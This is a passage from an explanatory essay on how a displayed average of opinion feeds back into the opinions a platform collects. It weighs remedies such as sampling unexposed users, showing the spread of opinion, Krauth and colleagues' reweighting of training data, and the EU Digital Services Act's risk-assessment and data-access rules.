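The most direct remedy is to compute the average only from opinions that the display hasn't influenced. A platform could ask people for their opinion before showing them the average, and use only these first answers. It could also hide the average from a rotating random sample of users, and compute it from their opinions.

In the two-group example, either method would keep the display at 0.44. People would still react to it, and the average opinion they expressed afterwards would be about 0.50, but that average would no longer feed back into the display and push opinion toward 0.60. The site would need to say that the display shows what people think before seeing it.

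The same methods limit the damage from a distorted display. With β = 0.9 and an offset of 0.02, anchored opinion would shift by 0.018 instead of 0.18, and unanchored opinion would shift by 0.02 instead of drifting to the end of the scale. If the people in the sample took a fifth of their opinion from conversations with people who had seen the display, the anchored shift would rise only to about 0.022.

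For questions that people answer repeatedly, first answers eventually become outdated, so a rotating sample is better. The sample must consist of people who have never seen the displayed average, because hiding it from users for a month won't restore their original opinions if nothing draws them back to those opinions.

Researchers have tested only part of this. The experiment on AI labels for news stories suggests that asking first may lower β as well as provide cleaner data. No experiment on people appears to have tracked a displayed average over many rounds to test whether using only unexposed opinions stops the build-up.

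Slower updating, separate aggregators for separate topics, and models that recognize repeated evidence are possible remedies too, each with the limits described earlier.

### Showing more, or explaining more

A platform could show the spread of opinion as well as the average. Someone who sees two large camps might feel less pressure to move toward a midpoint that few people hold. In the models, showing the spread helps only if it lowers β or makes reliance more equal. The platform also has to measure the spread among unexposed users. Otherwise it would show opponents at 0.52 and supporters at 0.72, hiding the fact that the opponents began at 0.2.

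In the closest experiment, by Lorenz and colleagues, participants' answers converged even when they saw every estimate. This suggests that showing people a chart of public opinion may not prevent convergence. But the experiment used factual questions and a list of only a few estimates, so the chart still needs a direct test.

Publishing the training weights and any adjustments would let outsiders find some distortions, such as a constant offset or extra weight for frequent posters, but not the effect of unequal reliance. The platform that settles at 0.60 uses equal weights and makes no adjustments, so outsiders would find no fault in its published method.

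After a platform shows a wrong average, going back to the true one is enough to correct the effect on anchored users, but not on unanchored ones. If unanchored users all rely equally on the displayed average and saw a number that was too high for one round, the platform would have to show them one that is too low by the same amount for another round.

### Correcting the training data

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) try to remove the effect of past recommendations from the training data. In their example, a recommender happens to show drama films to two people. Both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. Because both rate the films highly, the recommender keeps showing them drama and wrongly models their tastes as the same.

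The method gives more weight to ratings of items the system was unlikely to recommend. In its basic form, a rating for a film with a 10 percent chance of appearing counts five times as much as one for a film with a 50 percent chance. This makes the data resemble what random recommendations would have produced, without showing people random films. Further adjustments deal with items the system can't recommend twice to the same person.

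In simulations without real users, the method improved predictions more than earlier corrections did, and it could also make recommendations less alike. The theory assumes that a recommendation's effect on a rating is stable over time, and that recommending an item to one person doesn't change other people's ratings in the same round.

The method therefore corrects for which opinions the platform collects, but doesn't undo changes in the opinions themselves. If everyone sees the same average, each person had a 100 percent chance of seeing it, so the weights are all equal. Krauth and colleagues describe an extension for preferences that vary over time, but tracking a changed opinion doesn't recover the original one.

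For anchored users, a platform could in principle reverse the rule to estimate the opinion each person would hold without the display, x* = (x − βf)/(1 − β), where x is the recorded opinion, f is the displayed opinion and β is the person's reliance on the display. The platform would need to know β for each person, and at β = 0.9 the calculation would multiply any error in the recorded opinion by ten. A small sample of people who have not seen the display is probably more reliable than a large dataset corrected with this formula.

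### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators and researchers some ways to investigate such effects. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These rules don't cover a small forecasting site, which has far fewer users.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The assessment must consider recommender systems and "any other relevant algorithmic system", which seems broad enough to include a system that displays average opinion. Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures against these risks, and mentions testing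 and adapting algorithms. Neither article requires a particular experiment, so a company could rely on ordinary split tests that miss most of a shared effect.

Under Article 40, researchers who meet certain conditions can use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks. A national regulator can also approve researchers for access to internal data, under rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. The Commission gives A/B test results as one example of the data that researchers may request.

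In October 2025, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to access public data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

Access to data doesn't give researchers the right to run experiments on a platform. If they obtained the data from the split test in the example above, they would see an effect of 0.018. To work out that a full launch would move opinion by 0.18, they would also need to know that both groups' answers had gone into the same average.
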